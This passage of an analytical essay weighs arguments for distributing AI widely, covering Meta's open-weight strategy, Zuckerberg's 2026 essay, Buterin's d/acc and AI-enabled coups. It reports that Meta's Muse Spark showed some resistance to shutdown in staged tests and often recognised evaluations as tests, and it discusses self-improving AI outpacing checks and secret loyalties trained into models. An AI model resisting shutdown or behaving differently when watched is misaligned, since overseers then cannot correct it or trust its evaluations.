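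His evidence was Linux, the open source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Companies had once built their own closed versions of Unix, Linux's ancestor, and he said Linux overtook them in both security and features. The comparison is only partly sound, because openness probably helps people find flaws in a model much more than it helps them make repairs. A programmer who finds a hole in Linux can read the faulty line, correct it and send the correction to everyone. Nobody can read a fault in billions of weights that way, and Meta cannot make the people who downloaded a model replace it. Outsiders with the weights can still run experiments that a closed developer would not allow, such as retraining the model or studying its internal calculations.

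Zuckerberg proposed a search engine as the baseline for judging intentional harm. Because developers train models on information already on the internet, he would first ask whether a model helps someone do more harm than a few minutes of searching would. Researchers call this extra harm "marginal risk", and they usually include closed models and existing open models in the baseline. The baseline is reasonable, because banning something that everyone already has protects nobody. It suits a model that mostly retrieves facts, but it is less reassuring for one that can tell a novice why an experiment failed, since a search engine does not diagnose the novice's particular mistake. Zuckerberg expected that bad actors might one day use AI to invent new harms from public information, and he offered the argument about compute for that case.

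Some Americans wanted models kept closed so that China and other rival states could not get them. Zuckerberg replied that those states are good at espionage and most technology companies are bad at stopping it. He argued that closed models would therefore leave universities and small firms without the best AI, while the big companies and America's adversaries had it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg had admitted how easily hostile actors could steal the technology and that "his solution is to just give it to them for free".

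Miotti's retort is a little unfair, since Zuckerberg's point was that keeping models closed hurts friends without stopping enemies. But theft takes time and can fail, and companies can improve their security. Even if one intelligence service were certain to steal a model, far fewer people would have it than if any criminal could download it immediately.

### A safety argument that depends on inequality

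The letter's argument depends mostly on its claim about compute, which holds only if attackers and defenders have similar models and defenders have more compute. If a police agency can run 10,000 copies of a model and a gang can run ten equally good copies, the agency can devote a thousand times as much machine effort to catching the gang.

The second condition reverses the 2015 argument. Altman wanted to spread power so that no one could overwhelm everyone else, while in Zuckerberg's argument defenders are safe because they can overwhelm attackers. Wide access to weights gives both sides similar models, and the remaining inequality in hardware is supposed to keep order.

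But if superior power keeps small criminals in check, the agency would be even stronger if it had the best model and the gang had none. The compute argument therefore shows at most that open weights are tolerable, not that they are better than closed ones. The theft argument doesn't show that they are better either, because it concerns a different enemy. A gang usually can't steal a frontier model from a well-guarded company, so closing the weights works against it. A hostile state might steal one, but it also has a great deal of compute, so the check that Zuckerberg promised would be weak against it.

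Openness adds a benefit for small defenders, such as a hospital that needs to find holes in its own software and has no contract with a frontier laboratory. The size of that benefit depends on how many of them use the tools. Whether extra compute improves protection at all depends on the kind of attack, which is a question for formal models of attack and defence.

Meta's social networks are a favorable example for its argument because Meta controls them. It can see suspicious accounts, compare them with millions of others and delete them, and a fake profile that survives for a day does limited damage. No institution can similarly monitor what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. Miotti told TIME that an attacker "needs only to get lucky once", and that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

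Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, objected to the argument's reliance on large actors. "Not all 'large actors' are benevolent", he said, and the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. He added that, coming from Pakistan, he knew that cyberattacks and disinformation are much more dangerous in countries with young institutions and few resources. This second point is stronger, because where the state has little compute, a gang with a rented cluster may be the larger actor, and Zuckerberg's second condition then fails even without an authoritarian government.

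Zuckerberg now has a partial answer on authoritarian states. Chinese developers came to dominate the market for open weights, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in 2026 in *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. A repressive government therefore no longer needs an American release and gains little from another one, which was much less clear in July 2024. The larger problem with his argument remains. It relies on strong institutions to keep order, so it offers no protection against those institutions. Zuckerberg discussed that danger in his 2026 essay, though not in reply to Chaudhry.

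### The retreat

A year after the letter, Zuckerberg was more cautious about open source. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that AI beyond human ability was in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence. He expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", though it should share "the benefits of superintelligence" as broadly as possible. Sutskever had made the same distinction, between sharing the benefits of AI and sharing the science, in his 2016 email to Musk.

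Llama 4, released that April, was Meta's last large open model for some time. In April 2026 the company introduced its successor, Muse Spark, the first product of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and withheld the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described the closed model as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy; the company's shares jumped 6%. Fortune (2026) judged Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because at first Meta offered it only in its own products and to a few partners. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would later include open models.

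Meta may have acted out of caution or for commercial reasons. Three weeks after the launch, its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* disclosed a serious reason for caution. Meta's staff had tested Spark on scientific knowledge, diagnosing failed laboratory work and tasks closer to making weapons. They concluded that without safeguards the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, because they could not rule out that it would materially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta then trained and equipped the system to refuse dangerous requests, detect people who kept trying and monitor suspicious users over time. With those measures, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and cleared the model for use in its chatbot, Meta AI.

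Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. By Meta's own findings, releasing Spark's weights in April would therefore have removed most of the safeguards that made it acceptable.

The same report also contains evidence for release. Meta tested Spark and three unnamed open models on tasks that it regarded as bottlenecks for an attacker. On chemical threats, Spark scored 66.7 and the best open model 53.3. On biological threats, the open model led 56.3 to 50.0, and on carrying out an operation they tied at 92.0. If an open model that strong was already available, releasing Spark's weights would have added less risk than the "high risk" label suggests, though the tests measured what the models could do, not what people could do with them. Meta was now comparing its model's dangerous abilities with those of other powerful models, whereas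 in 2024 its comparison had been with a search engine.

Meanwhile the statement that selling access was not Meta's business went out of date. The company opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. For version 1.2, DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* listed a discounted tier at $0.10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $0.20 per million received. The discounts of 12.5-fold and 21.25-fold imply ordinary prices of $1.25 and $4.25. Customers on the discounted tier let Meta train future models on what they send. Selling access gave Meta the conflict of interest that Zuckerberg had seen in his competitors in 2024, when he suggested that they might be warning about open models because they needed to sell closed ones.

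### The return

Meta released weights again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits almost any use. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explained that Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one, in this case a Muse model. In *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 35 on its index of general ability, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2.

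The 22-point gap between Meta's open and closed models was slightly larger than the gain from Llama 4 to Glimmer. This is awkward for the 2024 letter, whose argument depended on everyone having similar generations of models. On the day of release, people who relied on Meta's downloads had a model close to the best small open models but well short of what Meta sold.

Meta narrowed the gap on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2, which Meta had already been selling. It runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which is little hardware for a model of its size but still out of reach for most households. TRT Haber noted that only days earlier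 Meta had announced a newer closed model and presented it as a rival to the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

The licence requires a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek sets no such limit. The clause won't stop criminals, who will not ask for an agreement, but it does a lot to keep cloud companies from undercutting Meta's own sales.

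Meta gave Muse Spark Open further safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met the release thresholds in its risk framework. The April assessment had relied partly on monitoring, which doesn't apply to downloaded copies. The most important questions are how the new model meets the thresholds without monitoring and whether its refusals survive fine-tuning. Meta answered neither in its announcement, which refers readers to a model card and a forthcoming full evaluation report.

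### Balance of power in the 2026 essay

Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, alongside Glimmer. In it, Zuckerberg names "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He writes that people with competing interests check one another, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence. This argument is in some ways closer to Altman's than his own earlier letter was. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks".

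He supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now, when the richer party often has the better lawyer. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, almost no system would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix vulnerabilities, making all systems safer than they are today. He makes the same comparison for business.

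Each example compares one person having the machine with everybody having it. Nobody in the debate proposes giving it to one person, and the serious alternatives lie in between, such as limiting it to several regulated companies or giving defenders access first. Zuckerberg supports a version of early access for defenders. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets the models, and he allows that the government might need "some period of advantage". The cybersecurity example describes the situation after everyone has finished repairing their systems and leaves out the difficult period before that.

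The two examples also differ because a trial has a judge, a date and two parties who know they are in a dispute, whereas a hacker chooses the time and the target, whose owner may not be paying attention. Equal tools might well make trials fairer and still leave a neglected hospital network open to attack.

Meta plans to offer free agents to billions of people and to sell extra compute by auction. Zuckerberg also writes that defenders will have more compute and so get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If that is right, a company that buys more compute will have a better superintelligent lawyer than the tenant it is evicting. If extra compute hardly matters in court, he needs to explain why it matters so much against criminals. Legal skill may reach a ceiling that hacking doesn't, so that a free AI lawyer would be good enough, but he does not make that argument.

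He also drops the 2024 condition that everyone has similar models. He now writes that defenders will sometimes have "more advanced models" and that society must make sure they always hold the greater power. His argument therefore depends on inequality more openly than before, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's main demand, a balance of power that favours individuals.

That tension is clearest in the passage on government tyranny, which bears directly on Chaudhry's objection. Zuckerberg writes that individuals should have their own superintelligence and a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, while government should have the tools it needs to enforce the law. Democracies with working courts ordinarily make this compromise between liberty and order, but in the states Chaudhry was talking about, the government would have better models, more compute and no courts to restrain it.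 Private agents would help dissidents there somewhat, but only if the state let them reach Meta's service or run a model at home.

### One benevolent superintelligence, or many agents

Zuckerberg rejects what he calls the conventional view that developers could, with enough time, align a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people want opposing things, so any single system would have to put some values above others and could not be benevolent to everyone.

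The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow. A good judge also puts some claims above others, and people do not usually call that malevolent. A single system could in principle let people live as they like and intervene only when they harm one another. Altman gives a better reason to fear a single superintelligence, which is that nothing can stop it if it goes wrong. Zuckerberg gives the same reason when he warns of a system "that cannot be checked by other systems". This reason does not depend on whether values conflict.

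Zuckerberg's alternative has a similar difficulty. He wants agents that share their users' goals within "important legal and safety boundaries". Someone has to set those boundaries for billions of agents, and Meta largely sets them for its own. He concedes that he should not be the only person deciding how the company deploys superintelligence, and gives its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The directors have some independence, but he controls the company and so has the final say over who they are.

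A change in the meaning of "distribute" matters more for the 2015 argument. The 2024 letter was about files that anyone could keep. In the essay, most people will receive superintelligence as a free agent that runs on Meta's computers, and open models are a secondary promise ("some open source models soon"). A hosted agent is more useful to an ordinary person than an 816-billion-parameter file, but it gives that person no control over Meta, which can alter or withdraw it. Sutskever's plan to share only the benefits of AI had the same weakness. By this looser standard, OpenAI and Anthropic also distribute AI widely, and Zuckerberg's contrast with them is only about whether a firm serves people or institutions.

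People who no longer hold the model's weights have to trust Meta instead. Axios contrasted Zuckerberg's promise of a private mode with Meta's current policy, under which the company may train on nearly everything people tell Meta AI outside a recently added incognito mode. The blog post *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”* argued that if the agent is free, the user is the product. That is a prediction, but a fair one given Meta's record.

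The essay also contains the control premise, in a stronger form than the founders ever gave it. Zuckerberg reasons that people will not adopt agents they cannot trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinize them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Popularity is weak evidence for this, because wide use exposes common faults but not necessarily the ones that appear only in rare situations or when an AI has the power to act on them. Meta's own April report gives some reason for concern. The testing organization Apollo Research had found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta followed up and found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta also saw some tendency to resist being shut down in staged scenarios. These findings show why user satisfaction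 cannot establish that a model is aligned, though they do not mean that Spark is disobedient in ordinary use.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pressed this point in the Associated Press report by Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. Aguirre asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter, and he wanted governments to arrange a pause. Zuckerberg does not answer him directly in the essay because he, like Altman, relies on many obedient agents to guard against a rebellious one.

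### The self-improving exception

Near the end, Zuckerberg raises a problem that could undo the scheme. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, a laboratory that does not give its AI substantial compute for this purpose will fall behind. But a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute, and become the single superintelligence he fears.

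His main remedy is for Meta and others to build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But a majority would not be enough if the self-improving system used its share much more efficiently. Let *s* be that system's share of the world's compute and *k* its gain in efficiency. It outweighs all the rest once *k*·*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 100, the threshold is just under 1%. If people directed 80% of all compute and the system had the other 20%, it would still have 25 times as much effective intelligence as they did.

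The remedy can work if everyone else gets the improvement quickly. If the rest of the world reaches a 50-fold gain while the leader has 100, the leader needs more than a third of all compute to dominate, and a majority held by people would protect them. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says that rivals absorb innovations "within months". His balance of power therefore depends on the gradual-progress premise, specifically on discoveries spreading faster than the system that makes them can pull ahead. Alexander raised this objection in 2015. To his credit, Zuckerberg acknowledges it in the essay, but he doesn't resolve it.

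He also mentions the possibility that several laboratories could reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems could check one another. He rightly doubts that anyone can count on those systems to be benevolent. Beyond that, he asks laboratories to watch for signs of harm and to "coordinate and adjust appropriately", which assumes that they would notice the harm in time and that the leading one would agree to stop.

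### Motive and merit

Critics have questioned Meta's motives from the start. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported doubters' claims that the company had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the competition. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) interpreted the 2026 essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg defends distillation as the freedom to learn from anything one can observe, a freedom that would benefit a company trying to catch up.

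Meta's decisions fit the commercial reading well. It opened its models when it was behind and had nothing to sell, then closed the first one it thought could compete and began selling access. It released the weights of version 1.2 once it had something newer, under a licence that protects its sales. Safety may have played a part in April 2026, when the company had evidence of a real hazard, but safety cannot explain the $20 million clause. Musk's xAI had followed much the same course. Meta's product line is a better guide to what it will publish next than Zuckerberg's essays are.

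None of this shows that Zuckerberg is wrong. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open source AI, and that shared access helps protect things like voting systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, and he wanted more competition. Lane makes better use of the suspicion about motive, because he accepts the argument against concentration and applies it to Meta.

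The case for releasing models like Glimmer is good. Similar models already exist, so the marginal risk is small, and small defenders get tools that no company can take away. The case weakens as models approach abilities that nobody else has released, because Meta can then no longer argue that similar models are already available. It is weakest on biology, where Zuckerberg asks for humility because there are few historical precedents. He proposes controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of cures. If "harmful examples" begin to emerge, he writes, Meta and others should adjust their strategy. A company can do that overnight for a closed model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

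## Decentralist arguments outside Meta

Unlike Zuckerberg, who was defending his company's strategy, many people who wanted AI spread widely had no model to release. They had their own answers to the question Levy asked Altman in 2015 about what would stop Dr. Evil. Altman had relied on many other AIs to stop him. Investors and programmers who distrusted regulation relied on markets and the law, and scientists relied on independent scrutiny. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doubted that anything already in place would stop him and wanted people to build defences first. Other writers feared concentrated power but did not expect open weights to do much to reduce it.

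### Markets and liberty

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, when governments were considering licences for developers of powerful models. He compared the politics of AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because it let them sell illegal whisky at a high price. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely warned about AI, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation kept out their competitors.

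Andreessen therefore feared a cartel of AI companies under government protection, which is a much milder version of the concentration premise than Altman's. He wanted no legal barriers to open source AI. But he also wanted the big companies to build as fast as they could, and he wanted America and its allies to dominate AI so that China would not. Someone who fears any single dominant holder would need a reason to think a dominant state is safer than a dominant firm.

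Unlike the founders, he stated the control premise outright. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people write and own, and that it is a category error to imagine it will decide to kill anyone, because it is not alive and wants nothing. This does not answer Alexander, who worried about a capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal. A machine can cause harm without having wishes of its own, as Google Maps did when it directed drivers over a cliff.

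Andreessen did not need to assume that AI's publishers would be disinterested, because he thought greed would lead them to spread it anyway. He argued that the owner of a new technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible. His example was Tesla, which sold expensive cars to pay for the development of cheaper ones. This explains well how products spread, but customers get to use an AI without controlling it. The argument also fails for abilities that are worth more to a company if it keeps them private. A laboratory whose AI could greatly speed up its own research might earn more by keeping that AI to itself.

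Jeremy Howard, a programmer who co-founded the teaching organization fast.ai, made a more careful argument a month later in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just joined academics in proposing safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. He argued that a rule demanding such a guarantee would in practice forbid developers to release the full model. The public would get a restricted version through an API, while the developer's staff, and any officials with access, could retrain the full one for any purpose. If AI proved as powerful as the regulators feared, people would fight to steal or seize that advantage, and the regulators would have created a dangerous concentration of power in the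 name of safety. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

He kept the premise that most people are good and supported it with history, arguing that elites had wrongly thought ordinary people unfit for books, schools and votes. He also relied on the stronger premise about access that comes with releasing complete models.

If AI proves extremely powerful, as Howard's argument supposes, that is a reason against release as well as against restriction. A small group could download a model that people would fight to seize and do terrible things with it. Howard showed that restricting very powerful AI would be dangerous, but not that releasing it would be less dangerous. He seems to have been aware of this, since he described a delicate balance between defending society and empowering society to defend itself.

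Some decentralists also make an evolutionary argument. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues that decentralized systems improve because users, developers and resources move from approaches that fail to ones that work. That is a good reason to have many developers. But this process removes products that disappoint their users, so it would not remove a model that successfully helps a user poison strangers. It also depends on people learning from failures, which is impossible if a failure kills everyone.

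In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, raised a problem with the access premise. He recalled the California hobbyists of the 1970s who disliked IBM's giant machines and believed that small, cheap computers could set people free. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. AI is moving in the opposite direction. According to "scaling laws", models improve as developers add compute, data and power, so the best systems run in ever larger data centres. Barak thought it possible that the few parties able to afford them would capture all the economic value they generate.

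Barak himself opposes centralization. He wrote that no party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, so he would object even to a benevolent machine that looked after everyone. He also distrusted appeals to safety, pointing out that there really were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and that Americans later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it. That comparison supports his view only if a country can also survive the dangers of AI. He wanted people to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, as America's founders did with checks and balances, but he did not explain how to do that when the hardware favours a few owners.

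### Scrutiny instead of rival AIs

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety, Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published a Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness. Its more than 70 initial signatories included LeCun and Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher. They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can misuse them, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power.

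The signatories hoped that independent researchers would learn what models can do and how they fail, that regulators would get better tools for monitoring them, and that new companies focused on responsible AI could start more easily. They did not claim that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. Their argument hardly depends on the good-majority premise, because a few hundred competent researchers could do most of this work even if the public were indifferent. It also treats the control premise, that AI does what its user wants, as a research question rather than an assumption, since scrutiny is supposed to show when AI does not.

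But if the benefit comes from a few hundred researchers, a developer could give those researchers access and withhold the weights from everyone else. The best reply is that the developer would choose who examines its model. It could exclude a hostile researcher, forbid certain experiments or end the programme after an embarrassing result, but it could do none of this to a researcher who had the weights on her own machine. The signatories asked for a range of approaches "from open source to open science", so they were not committed to releasing every model. Like Zuckerberg's comparison with Linux, their claim about scrutiny is weakened by the fact that finding a flaw does not repair it.

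LeCun went further than the statement and rejected the idea that an intelligent system will want to take control. He thought engineers could give AI objectives and guardrails that keep it subservient to people, and refine these over time as they had made jet engines reliable. He also doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI and expected progress to come in stages, with machines as clever as a cat long before machines as clever as a person. He thus held both premises that the founders had not stated, but he defended them as scientific judgements, so anyone who disagrees with him about the science has little reason to accept his confidence about safety.

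In an interview with TIME in early 2024, he also sounded much like Altman, saying that smarter, good AIs would take down badly behaved ones. But his most distinctive argument concerned information. He expected people to get most of their knowledge through AI assistants, and he did not want a handful of American companies to decide what those assistants tell them. He argued that countries and communities should be able to adapt open models to their own languages and values, for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. This argument does not depend on superintelligence, or on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and it is probably the most durable decentralist case for open weights. It supports releasing good models for general use, but not necessarily ones with dangerous scientific skills.

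LeCun worked for Meta at the time, but he had held these views about machine intelligence for years, and the information argument does not depend on his employer.

### Buterin's d/acc

Andreessen published a second manifesto in praise of technology in October 2023, and Buterin replied a month later in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that even a decade of delay does terrible harm. But he thought AI was different, because it is a new type of mind that might overtake people and become the dominant species. He argued that a superintelligent system could pursue any goal better with more resources and with no one able to switch it off, so humans would be in its way. He cited a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average gave a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone. He also wrote that nobody knows how to give an AI the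 goal of protecting people in a way that holds up in unexpected situations. He therefore rejected the control premise, which Andreessen had treated as obvious.

Yet his fear of concentration was at least as strong as Altman's. He quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even bad empires left people some freedom. The ruler could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials. AI could do the watching, and robot armies could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could use similar technology to control a whole country. (Altman had privately proposed a group of that size in 2015.)

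Buterin polled people on social media, asking whether they would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. He ran nine versions, varying the platform and the monopolist. Most respondents chose to wait in all nine, and in seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small and probably drew mostly on his own followers, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. But they suggest that many people sympathetic to decentralization would accept a delay, an option Altman had dismissed in his first email to Musk. Buterin also wondered whether governments might ban the most advanced research and require developers to open-source every model that was still allowed.

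He also considered the 2015 argument, under the name "polytheistic AI", and called it "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He drew on his own work on Ethereum, whose designers wanted no single program to run more than half of the network. They cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%, but only through coordinated effort, and many ordinary markets drift towards monopoly without such effort. He expected balance to be harder to keep among superintelligent AIs, because the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead, after which nobody could restore the balance. Even if the balance held, he thought people would end up as the pets of the AIs balancing one another.

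This criticism is in one respect more damaging than Alexander's, because it does not depend on a hard takeoff. Even without one, the balance tends to fail unless someone keeps working to maintain it.

### Turning a premise into a task

Buterin's alternative was d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He proposed speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, especially those that do not require a powerful central authority. He argued that freedom thrives where defence is easy. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a decentralized government, for example, while the open Eurasian steppe favoured conquerors.

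Switzerland's advantage came from its geography, but people would have to build the equivalent against AI. Buterin sorted this work into four kinds. Physical defence includes local power supplies that survive a war, and biological defence covers pandemics. Cyber defence covers cases where everyone can tell who the attacker is, such as hacking. "Info" defence covers disputed cases, such as misinformation. For these he admired Community Notes, which displays corrections on X when users from opposing political camps approve of them.

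Biology shows most clearly how this differs from Altman's plan. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect six others. If filtered indoor air prevents 60% of those infections, the number falls to 2.4. If 60% of infected people then learn from a quick test that they are ill, stay at home and infect nobody, it falls to 0.96. Each case now leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak dies out without anyone having to find or outwit the person who released the virus. The argument still relies partly on a well-meaning majority, since 60% of infected people must stay at home, but they only need to be considerate, not stronger than the attacker.

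Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends in much the same way. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (2024), he described a harsher case to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, in which each infected person infects 18 others and 45% of the victims die. With the measures in the example, each case would still cause 2.88 more. Unless more people stayed at home, the filters alone would have to prevent about 86% of infections, so he also wants early detection in wastewater and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make within weeks.

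Unlike Altman, Buterin does not assume that defenders will win. He wrote in 2025 that he wanted technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He also criticized people who promote decentralized AI and neglect defence. He argued that they might avoid a dictatorship by the group they fear, but that where attack is easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or that someone will offer protection and then rule permanently. If open release led to a series of disasters, frightened voters might well demand the central control that decentralists wanted to prevent.

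Buterin's historical evidence is weaker than his argument. To show that people can steer technology, he pointed out that governments had repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up London's smog through deliberate action. But they acted after years of visible damage, and the first serious attack with a new biological weapon, or the first AI that escapes control, may not leave years to respond.

### The problem of time

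Buterin thought the best criticism of his first essay came from people who worry about AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if strong AI were half a century away. But they thought it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, so somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. He accepted this in the 2025 sequel and suggested two ways to gain time.

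He preferred legal liability. Users would pay for the harm they do with AI, and the companies that run or develop the models would pay when users are too poor or too anonymous. He also proposed making owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give a laboratory, for example, a strong reason to secure its machines. He admitted that liability for companies that run AI services would do little if the most powerful models turned out to be open, though he expected them to be closed.

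If liability was not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and at least one of the three would have no military ties. One set of signatures would cover every chip in the world, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer hardware would stay outside the scheme, and small open models would keep running on people's own machines.

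This is a surprising proposal from someone who fears central authority. In 2024 he had warned Wiblin that many people would try to seize control of any organization strong enough to enforce a pause. The all-or-nothing design addresses part of that worry well, since whoever gained control could only stop everyone, including themselves. But any one of the three bodies could stop all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions in return for its signature. States might also build chips without the lock. Buterin knew that both measures were temporary. He estimated that laptops will probably be able to do in five years what supercomputers can do today.

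That estimate does not contradict Barak, because any given ability gets cheaper while the best systems get bigger. Ordinary people therefore get a given level of power a few years after the leaders do. That may be enough to keep them safe if AI improves gradually, but otherwise the power may come too late to matter.

In the long run, Buterin hopes that people will merge with AI, first through tools that respond constantly to their users and later through brain-computer interfaces. Musk proposed much the same in 2016, but Buterin wants a security-focused open source movement to lead because such devices would read and write people's thoughts. He does not fully reconcile this hope with his 2023 argument that a society where humans insist on control would lose to one where they let AI take control. If that argument is right, companies that let AI act alone should beat companies that build tools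 for people, and liability would have to be heavy enough to cancel the advantage.

Defence is also hard to fund. Clean air protects people who never bought a filter, so firms earn too little from providing it. *reply to vitalik on d acc* describes the problem as cultural. For d/acc to last, people would have to keep refusing to build technology that fails its test, and keep admiring those who refuse, long after Buterin and his followers are dead. Incentives often shape culture, and here they favour building such technology. Buterin's best answer is a set of schemes for funding public goods, including one in which human jurors judge small questions about which projects matter and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest. None of these schemes yet funds defence on a scale close to that of investment in AI.

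### Buterin in 2026

In February 2026, Buterin still opposed "undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). That spring he debated its best-known defender, Guillaume Verdon, who runs the start-up Extropic and writes as Beff Jezos in favour of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted the recording in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon wanted progress as fast as possible, while Buterin wanted more care, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

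They also discussed whether anyone can steer acceleration, which is their main disagreement. If nobody can, d/acc is only a list of hopes. But in that case nobody can guarantee the decentralized outcome either, and Buterin has already explained why he thinks an unsteered race will end in a monopoly.

In December he turned to the opposite proposal, which EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* calls "Plan C". Safety-minded laboratories would race ahead of less trusted actors and then push for a worldwide halt. Alexander had similarly hoped in 2015 that Dr. Good would get a head start. Buterin objected that the plan could breed mistrust among the safety-minded laboratories, and called for wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models. Such mistrust has a precedent in the 2017 quarrel over control among OpenAI's founders.

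Buterin supports open weights, but as one part of a programme that relies on its other parts for safety. He accepts the concentration premise but rejects the control premise. He no longer assumes that progress will be gradual, and proposes ways to make it gradual if it isn't.

### Dividing power without publishing weights

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that concentrated control of AI could let one person or a small group seize a country. Today a coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI could remove the need for their cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later uses. Or a few people at the top of a leading laboratory could have sole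 access to AI with unmatched abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy.

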